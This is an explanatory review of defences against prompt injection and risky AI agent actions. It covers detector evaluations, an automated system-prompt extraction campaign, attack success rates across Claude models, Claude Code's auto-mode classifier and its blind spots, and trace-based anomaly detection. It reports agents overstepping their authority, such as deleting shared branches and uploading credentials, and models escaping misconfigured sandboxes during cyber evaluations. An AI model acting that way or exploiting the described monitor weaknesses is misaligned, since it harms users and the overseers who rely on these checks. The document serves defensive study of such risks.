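Most published figures for detectors come from fixed collections of attacks. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated methods to search for attack text that works, while developers of defences still tested mainly against handwritten templates. AI companies also differ in how they test. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's April 2026 safety report on GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in a single section, with tests limited to known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services.

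Munirathinam's results show that a detector's score can fall sharply from one kind of test to another. One of prompt-shield's detectors borrows from forensic linguistics and looks for a sudden change of writing style within a document, which might mean that someone else inserted a passage. It reached a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on an artificial test set that Munirathinam released with it. Munirathinam then had a language model generate 50 new business documents, 30 of them with reworded injections, and the score fell to zero. Combining this detector with the rules and the detector for reworded attacks worked better. The combination's published scores imply that it caught 22 of the 30 attacks and raised false alarms on two of the 20 clean documents.

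These attacks were new to the detectors, but nobody had designed them to evade detection. When Munirathinam wrote 20 attacks to evade the detector for reworded attacks, using knowledge of how it works, its detection rate fell from 19 out of 20 to none. The samples are very small, but developers who test their own tools have little reason to exaggerate failures like these.

Larger tests had similar results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Narisetty and colleagues summarise, found that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences. The input detector in the AutoDojo tests also did much worse against adaptive attacks.

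Narisetty and colleagues attribute the gap to fixed benchmarks, which measure resistance to attacks chosen before the defence existed. Jacob and colleagues add that many trained defences get worse over time as stronger attacks appear. A detector's score on a public benchmark therefore depends partly on when it was tested.

### Nine defence configurations against one persistent attacker

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports what happens when an automated attacker keeps trying for hundreds of rounds. Most of the team works at Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's products. The team put three made-up secrets, including an access token, into a chatbot's system prompt. The attacker, a separate program driven by a language model, wrote ten messages per round, scored the replies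 for leaked text and used the most successful messages to write the next ten. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. In total, the team sent more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations.

The table shows the round in which each configuration first produced a reply that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for leaked text. Each secret counted for 0.3, so a score that high usually meant all three had leaked.

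| Configuration | Round of near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| No defence | 9 |
| Input screening: pattern rules plus a judge model | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| System prompt ranked above the user's text | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | None in 500 (minor leaks only) |
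| Output filter alone | None in 500 |
| All defences together | None in 500 |

The output filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran each of the two configurations with this filter three times, for 500 rounds per run, and recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks each would make 30,000.

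Input screening failed first among the five single defences that broke, even though it combined two of the designs described above. Deep and colleagues argue convincingly that an input detector has the harder task, because an attacker can phrase a request in endlessly many ways, while the output filter only has to look for a few known strings. The order of the failures is weaker evidence, since the team reports just one long campaign for each of these defences and the first two failures came only ten rounds apart.

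The result comes from a narrow task in which the chatbot's own user tried to make it repeat particular secrets word for word. The study didn't cover indirect injection, the main danger for agents that read web pages and email. An agent that follows a planted instruction may delete a file or pay the wrong person without producing any string that a filter could search for.

The perfect score is also partly due to how the team measured success. The filter and the scoring program both looked for exact matches, so a reply that reworded or encoded a secret would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a second check that looks at meaning. The study is good evidence that code outside the model can reliably block known strings, but it doesn't show that no secret got out.

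Its most useful lesson for input detectors is that short tests can miss serious leaks. The defence with security rules at both ends of the prompt leaked something in 0.4% of cases over 25 rounds, and never anything serious. Over 277 rounds the rate was 3.8%, and the worst reply scored 0.95. In the long campaigns, the attacker typically got almost nothing for many rounds and then nearly everything at once. A short test would have ended before then, and Deep and colleagues advise against trusting any test of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds.

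### Small failure rates over many attempts

If attack attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, an attack with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. These figures measure the model's own resistance, not a detector's. If each of 100 attempts had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 9.5% of the time. The reported 5–6% is lower, but rounding could account for the whole difference, because a rate that rounds to 0.1% may be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, which gives between 4.9% and 13.9% after 100 attempts.

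The same comparison is possible for other models. Narisetty and colleagues quote figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. From the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which is the developer's report on its safety tests, VentureBeat took figures for the model working through a graphical interface. The remaining rows come from the system card Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. They use a benchmark from the security-testing company Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks that worked well in public hacking competitions. In these tests, the Claude models had no protection specific to prompt injection.

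| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Calculated, if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The reported figure is always lower than the calculated one, and for the two older models the gap is too large to be explained by rounding. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If 90 out of 100 scenarios never fail and the other 10 have a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, the average for a single attempt is 0.1%, as before. After 100 attempts, an attacker would have succeeded in about 63% of the ten weak scenarios, which is only 6.3% of the total. The formula therefore overstates the average risk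 when weaknesses are concentrated in a few scenarios, but the risk in those scenarios is much higher than the average.

Repeated attempts on one agent are not independent if the attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts then have a better chance than earlier ones. Attempts on different victims are not independent either. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the message works on one agent, it will probably work on many others that run the same model and the same detector. The attacker can make a hundred attempts to find such a message and then use it on every target.

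Still, a hundred attempts are harder to make in practice than in a test. Anthropic notes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that each attempt increases their chance of being noticed.

### What a detector adds to current models

Anthropic's input detectors, called prompt injection probes, inspect tool results before the model acts on them and are part of auto mode in Claude Code. In the September card, Anthropic reports results for the same attacks with the probes on and off, which isolates their effect.

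The attacks came from Shade, an automated Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks by trial and error. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the same scenarios with newer models, making 200 attempts at each. It later trained a stronger version for longer, using more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did. All the models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before acting.

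| Attacker and model | Probes off | Probes on |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade, Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Earlier Shade, Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) |
| Earlier Shade, Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 0.09% (5 of 40) |
| Stronger Shade, Fable 5.1 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Stronger Shade, Opus 5 | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Stronger Shade, Sonnet 5 | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

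The probes, which run in the background, reduced successful attempts by around 80% on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, whichever version of the attacker Gray Swan used. But they barely helped against repeated attempts. With 200 attempts, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario against Opus 5 and in 36 of the 40 against Fable 5.1. On Sonnet 5, which resisted the stronger attacker best without probes, they reduced successes by only about a fifth.

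The Fable 5.1 rows mostly show results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate safety classifier sends Opus 4.8 the requests that look related to hacking, and the coding attacks often triggered the classifier. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests in the test with the earlier attacker and about 64% in the test with the stronger one. Every successful attack without probes came through Opus 4.8. None of the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, 369 in one test and 2,826 in the other, led to a successful attack.

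Rerouting also makes it hard to compare system cards. In July, Anthropic reported that Shade's attacks on Opus 5 in coding succeeded 0.56% of the time, with thinking on and probes off. In September the rate was 2.68%, probably because the newer tests included rerouting, which sent 57% of Opus 5's requests to Opus 4.8. Rerouting was a safeguard against a different kind of misuse, but it had made the product easier to attack with hostile instructions. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

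Results also depend on the kind of task. In 14 scenarios where agents worked through a graphical interface, two of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 with or without the probes. On the older Fable 5, the probes reduced the attack success rate only from 2.50% to 1.93%. In 110 browser scenarios, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in auto mode, compared with 2.64% of attempts when it had no safeguards. But auto mode also checks the agent's actions, so this result doesn't show how much the input detector contributed.

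Anthropic regards the coding tests as much harsher than real conditions because the attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test. But they may be too gentle in one respect, because Gray Swan ran Shade unchanged and the attacker couldn't adjust to the probes during the test. Anthropic also gives no false positive rate with these figures. A detector that flagged every document would stop every attack, so readers can't tell from the success rate alone whether the probes would be practical for anyone else.

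### The case for keeping detectors

Few people who use detectors claim that they stop a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues, who are sceptical, accept that some of these defences keep the success rate of non-adaptive attacks low and are useful as one layer among several. They object to treating them as a guarantee, because repeated attempts make it increasingly likely that one will succeed. Such defences reduce the number of incidents but set no upper limit on it.

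For many organisations, fewer incidents would be reason enough to use a detector. Much hostile text is likely to be copied or lightly edited from known attacks, and in Munirathinam's tests pattern rules alone caught about nine in ten of the blunt attacks. Companies that build agents also use detectors. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft runs a detector called Prompt Shields alongside hardened system prompts and a technique for marking untrusted text.

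Detectors also give useful warnings. If a sandbox works silently, its operator doesn't learn who has been planting instructions in the company's documents. If a detector misses one attack in ten, and the misses are independent, an attacker will on average set off nine alarms before one attack gets through. An operator who notices the second or third alarm could block the sender or remove the document. Prompt-shield automates part of this response by recording suspicious inputs.

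This advantage disappears if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-source detector and test attacks on it in private, so Munirathinam assumes that attackers know its code and thresholds. An attack that has already beaten a private copy may set off no alarm. Attackers can't download the information that each installation builds up for itself, such as its record of earlier suspicious inputs, and Munirathinam considers techniques that rely on such information stronger.

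The warnings are also of little use if people miss the real ones among false alarms. An operator can reduce false alarms by scanning only content from outside the organisation, or by having a slower, more accurate judge check flagged passages before a person sees them.

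## Judging each action before it runs

A planted instruction that gets past an input detector does no harm until the agent acts on it. An action gate can stop the resulting tool call, as well as harmful calls caused by the model's own mistakes. Auto mode in Claude Code is the best-documented gate in wide use.

### Why Anthropic automated the approvals

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests by August 2026, up from about 93% earlier. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans and only 3% of its requests for single actions, so Anthropic suspects that many people were approving actions by reflex. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

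The agents also made mistakes worth catching. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal log. Agents deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a live database. In each case, no attacker was involved, and the model took more initiative than the user wanted.

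Auto mode hands these approvals to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether a call may run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a safer alternative to turning off the prompts for long jobs.

### How a tool call reaches the classifier

In a case Anthropic adapted from its log, a developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, some on the developer's computer and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them.

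Many tool calls never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow or forbid particular commands, and a built-in allowlist of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Auto mode suspends user rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule that allows all Python commands. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

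Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier. Checking each one would slow down routine coding, and developers can review and undo edits with version control, which records changes to a project.

This exemption is riskier when a file in the folder controls a running system. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance tasks. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits that skipped the classifier, and 51 of those went beyond what the user had authorised. When the agents couldn't find the usual command-line tool, they edited the system's state files directly, but they weren't trying to evade the classifier. The simulated projects kept those files in the project folder, so ordinary coding would probably produce fewer such cases. Claude Code does require the classifier's approval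 for edits to certain protected paths.

The command to delete branches does reach the classifier, which works in two stages. In the first, the model is told to block if in doubt and produces a single yes-or-no token. If it allows the call, the command runs immediately. Otherwise, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so only the few that look suspicious need the slower reasoning.

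The classifier compares the call with more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security or bypassing review. It then checks whether any of a short list of exceptions applies and whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. The developer in the example may have meant only the local branches, and the deletion is irreversible, so the classifier should block it.

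Users can clear many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but they have to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. According to Anthropic's documentation, "you can force-push" isn't enough to allow a force push, which overwrites a branch's shared history, because the user has to name the branch. Users can also state limits, such as "don't push". The classifier rereads these limits from the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that stated it. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

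### What the classifier can and cannot read

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withholds the agent's own messages and the tool results.

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier because they could lead it to a bad decision, for instance through a claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. This also prevents the classifier from using the agent's reasoning as evidence. If an agent's actions look harmless but its reasoning reveals a harmful aim, only a separate monitor that reads the reasoning would detect that aim.

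Withholding tool results protects the classifier from prompt injection. A file might tell the agent to send the project's secret settings to a web address "for validation". The classifier never reads the file, but it can still block the transfer because the user didn't ask for it. Without tool results, though, the classifier can't check where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search or invented it.

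In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls, without the user's messages, gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Anthropic has since given the classifier some context from more reliable sources. When a command could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code first checks whether there are any and tells the classifier the result. The classifier also receives the project's file of standing instructions for the agent.

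### Warnings, delegated work and repeated denials

Anthropic's prompt injection probes scan the tool results that the classifier doesn't receive. If they detect a likely injection, they leave the text in place and add a warning to the agent to distrust it and keep to the user's request. An attack then has to get past the probes, divert the agent, and produce a tool call that the classifier accepts. Anthropic considers this much harder than getting past either layer alone, although that depends on how often both layers miss the same attacks.

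Agents can also delegate part of a job to a subagent. In the subagent's session, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so an unauthorised task would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare it with the user's request. It checks the subagent's actions in the usual way, then reviews the whole record at the end in case the subagent has read something hostile. If it finds a problem then, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a security warning at the top.

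When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. False positives are tolerable because the agent can keep working. Long jobs would rarely finish if every block ended the session. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a job with 200 reviewed calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming the errors are independent.

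But retries also give a compromised agent more chances. After 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can't change either number.

An unattended run may have nobody to ask, so at launch Claude Code ended the run when it reached either limit. It now lets the agent continue but still blocks the action. This avoids losing hours of work to a few false positives, but it removes the limit on repeated attempts in the sessions where a person is least likely to notice them.

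### Error rates on three test sets

Anthropic published results for the version of auto mode it launched in March, using three sets of tool calls.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees' agents | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

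The reasoning stage clears about 95% of the harmless calls that the fast filter flags. It also lets through some dangerous calls, including about one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter had caught and one in 25 of the data thefts. Without this stage, the gate would miss fewer dangerous calls but block roughly one harmless call in twelve, and many users would probably turn it off.

The 17% figure comes from about nine missed actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so auto mode could miss anywhere from one overeager action in ten to more than one in four.

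The results are also uncertain because the 52 cases leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It also used them to tune the fast filter and to decide what the classifier should receive, so the classifier might do worse on new cases. The data theft set is much larger, but its examples are artificial.

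In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had consented to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the classifier might treat this as permission for a force push. It might also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects. Better detection of dangerous commands wouldn't solve this problem, because the missing information is about what the user wants.

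### When the user's request is unclear

Ji and colleagues designed their tasks to test this weakness. In a typical task, a user asks the agent to cancel some old jobs on a shared computer, where similar jobs belong to other people. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised actions. Even among the actions the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Agents completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without it. These miss rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work.

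In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. They then added a sentence to each request specifying which targets the agent was allowed to change, and had the gates judge the same recorded actions again.

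| Gate | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked | Unauthorised actions allowed, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% | 20% | 2% |

The samples are small and the gates' verdicts are inconsistent. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 unauthorised actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Still, stating the limits greatly improved all three products' results.

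Yang and colleagues also found that 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without specifying whose, and the answer key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted. No classifier could have inferred that rule, so the high miss rates are partly due to the benchmark's unstated rules. They also show a weakness in auto mode, because Anthropic's own standard classes a target that the agent picked for itself as unauthorised. The classifier should therefore have blocked many of these actions and left the agent to ask the user.

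A stronger model didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's checks on Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused all 197 second-stage reviews and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The study also found that withholding tool results can make a classifier miss unauthorised actions. Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same checking procedure and clearly stated limits. For commands that cancelled a job by its identification number, the models missed 60% of the unauthorised ones without tool results and 4% with them, because only the earlier results showed who owned each job. The test included no injected text, so it doesn't show how many new errors the classifier would make if exposed to hostile content.

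Clear limits helped the agents even more than the gates did. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorised action. However, Yang and colleagues took these limits from the answer key. Real users would have to write their own and would sometimes leave something out.

A gate that relies on the user's consent is also weak when someone has deceived the user, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction came in the user's own message. Anthropic has added hard denies, which are actions the classifier should never approve even at the user's request, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

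### Evidence since auto mode became the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It later extended the default to interactive sessions on almost every plan. Anthropic justifies the change mainly by comparing auto mode with human reviewers.

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so adding this kind of human review would have caught very little more.

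The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting real work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

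Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose auto mode may do different work from people who don't, and a model graded the harm.

Two outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept from Anthropic, so it hadn't simply learned the examples it was shown.

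Trajectory Labs tested indirect prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against any of three current Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models, so the gate had almost nothing to stop. The attacks were also optimised for an older model, Opus 4.7. A gate had more to stop with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% when it used automatic review, although the two settings may differ in other ways.

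Less than two weeks after the default changed, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported defeating auto mode on Opus 5 in 10 of 15 trials across three set-ups, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The sample is small, but it shows that zero successes in a fixed test did not mean zero risk. In a few runs, the agent noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command, as Willison (2026) notes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

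Crosley argues that Anthropic's response shows auto mode isn't the layer developers should depend on. Anthropic's documentation likewise says auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and Anthropic earlier described the gate as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. Rehberger also advises running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access.

### A stricter gate for safety tests

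Anthropic built another gate after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It disclosed three such incidents in July 2026. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that a third party had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that researchers could measure their abilities. Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed.

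Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and added a classifier that looks for models aggressively probing their test environment, trying to escape it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Auto mode, by contrast, lets the agent try something else. The stricter response makes sense here because wrongly interrupting a test does little harm compared with another break-in, and a model that has just tried to escape shouldn't get a second attempt.

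This gate also serves as a backup if the sandbox fails. Anthropic reviewed its recent evaluations and found that models had exploited several sandbox misconfigurations, although none of these had led to the compromise of an outside system. The company added the classifier and moved its riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes.

### Using a gate with or without a sandbox

A gate adds protection when a sandbox has to permit the harmful action. One of Anthropic's agents was asked to set up read-only access to billing information and tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Another requested commands that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A sandbox on the developer's computer cannot control what an agent with valid credentials does to a remote system. Narrower credentials could have prevented both actions, but someone would have had to foresee the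 problem. Auto mode blocked both actions by comparing them with what the user had asked for.

Claude Code can also use the gate to decide which hosts a sandboxed command may connect to. Sandboxed commands have no network access by default, so the agent lists the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. If the classifier approves, the sandbox allows connections to those hosts for that command only. The classifier can still make a bad decision, but ordinary software limits the damage by blocking connections to any other host.

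Without a sandbox, a call that the gate wrongly allows runs with whatever access the developer has. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode has to compensate when other boundaries aren't available, and describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. The gate is a clear improvement over turning off all permission checks. But using it instead of a sandbox replaces a fixed limit with a judgement that is sometimes wrong, so a model that is overeager or following planted instructions can reach files and credentials that the sandbox would have blocked.

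Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Reviewers are more likely to do this well if auto mode handles routine requests, since testers in Anthropic's study missed more dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen.

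## Detecting abnormal behaviour across a session

An action gate checks one tool call at a time, but some harmful sessions contain no single call that looks wrong. An agent might query a customer database, compress the result and upload the file. Many agents do each of these things every day, and the harm comes from the combination. Anomaly detection can catch such combinations because it examines the whole trace.

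### Origins in intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces the idea of detecting abnormal behaviour to a 1980 report by James P. Anderson, who had described the reference monitor eight years earlier. Anderson wanted to catch people using someone else's account. They would probably use it differently from its owner, so the computer's audit records might show activity at odd hours, unusually large amounts of data, or access to unfamiliar files.

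Denning (1987) turned this into a general model. Statistical profiles describe how each user or program normally uses the system's resources. Rules update the profiles from the audit records and flag behaviour that departs from them. Because the model doesn't depend on knowing any particular weakness or type of attack, it can in principle catch attacks that nobody has seen before, which is still the main attraction of anomaly detection.

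*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) profiled programs instead of people. A program makes system calls to ask the operating system for services, such as opening a file. The researchers recorded the calls during normal runs, slid a short window along the record, and stored each pair of calls within the window, along with their order and distance apart. In a new run, any such pair missing from this database counted as a mismatch. In their worked example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produced 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

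They tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent it 112 artificial messages, chosen to cover as many normal variations as possible. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries, and almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Successful attacks had mismatch rates of 0.3% to 4.2%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts kept forwarding the same email to each other, had a rate of 1.8%, higher than some of the attacks. A high rate therefore showed that a run was unusual, but someone still had to investigate the cause.

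### From a log to an alarm

Detectors for agents follow similar steps but analyse tool calls instead of system calls. Suppose an agent prepares a daily report by querying a database, generating a PDF and emailing it to a manager.

First, software has to collect the trace. A gateway, which relays requests between the agent and its tools, can record each call and its result without access to the model. Sensors on the machine that runs the agent's code can add system events, such as new processes and network connections. If the agent asks to run a script, the gateway records one call, while the sensors record what the script does.

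The detector then turns the trace into features it can compare. The simplest are counts, such as the number of calls, the number of different tools and the share of calls that change something. Other detectors keep the order of the calls, or convert their text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A detector can also build a graph in which each call is a point and lines join related calls. For the report agent, a line might join the database query to the PDF step that uses its result.

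Next, the detector learns a baseline from past sessions. Some detectors learn only from harmless sessions. Others also train on labelled attacks and learn to tell the two apart, so strictly speaking they are classifiers. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes another approach, which tests for regularities within the current session and needs no history.

The detector scores each new trace and flags it if the score passes a threshold. If the report agent compresses the query result and uploads it to an unfamiliar address, both the new tools and the new order of calls should raise the trace's score.

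A system that scores sessions while they are running can pause the agent, but one that scores them after they finish can only alert an analyst. The analyst might then revoke the agent's credentials, undo its changes and look for other affected sessions.

### How TraceAegis builds its baseline

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for agents that follow fairly regular workflows. Its main example is a clinic agent that takes a patient's symptoms, chooses the right departments, and fetches each department's checklist for the visit.

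TraceAegis uses only what a gateway can record: the tools called, their inputs and outputs, and the order of the calls. Liu and colleagues chose this data because an organisation may be unable to obtain an agent's full prompts or internal reasoning.

TraceAegis uses past normal traces to arrange the tools in levels. It first places each tool according to its earliest position in any trace, then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the traces. In the clinic, the tool that lists valid symptoms comes first, the tool that recommends departments comes second, and the 18 departments' checklist tools share the third level. Tools on the same level can run in any order, so it is normal for a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort to get the orthopaedics checklist either before or after the psychiatry one.

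TraceAegis then splits each trace into execution units, each of which follows one path down the levels. This patient's trace becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry. The split greatly reduces what the detector has to learn, because the more than 260,000 combinations of departments that patients could need are all built from the same 18 units, one for each department.

A language model reads each unit and writes a rule for it, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then merges the rules for units with the same sequence of tools into one, such as "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

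When a new trace arrives, TraceAegis first checks whether each unit's sequence of tools has appeared before. If one hasn't, it flags the trace. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the details satisfy the rules. A trace in which a patient with foot pain is sent to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the first check but fail the second. The second check is lenient because each set of conditions needs only one item with a similar meaning, and a missing value matches anything. This probably prevents some false alarms, but it also lets an attacker do more without being flagged.

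The initial baseline must contain no hijacked sessions. New traces can add relationships between tools but never remove old ones, so if one gets into the history, the order of calls in that hijacked session will continue to count as normal.

### What TraceAegis caught

Existing benchmarks consisted mostly of short sessions with obvious injections, so Liu and colleagues built their own, covering the clinic agent and a procurement agent that sends purchase requests to the right part of a company. Each agent has 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half the abnormal traces contain unfamiliar, malicious sequences, such as a search for sensitive files. The rest follow familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

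TraceAegis, using DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, caught 96.3% of the abnormal traces in the clinic and 93.3% in procurement. DeepSeek-V3 without TraceAegis caught 77.7% and 75.7%. The published scores imply that TraceAegis also flagged about 3% of harmless clinic traces and 7% of harmless procurement traces. The choice of model matters a great deal, since the false positive rate in the clinic rose to about 36% with the much smaller Gemma 3 27B.

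Whether unfamiliar sequences or wrong content was harder to catch depended on the agent. In procurement, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with each of the five models tested, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 traces with the wrong content. In the clinic, it did slightly better on wrong content than on unfamiliar sequences with four of the five models. With DeepSeek-V3, it caught 148 traces with the wrong content and 141 unfamiliar sequences. The levels were the most important part of the design. Without them, the F1 score for DeepSeek-V3 in the clinic fell from 0.965 to 0.756, because the language model mixed several departments' rules together.

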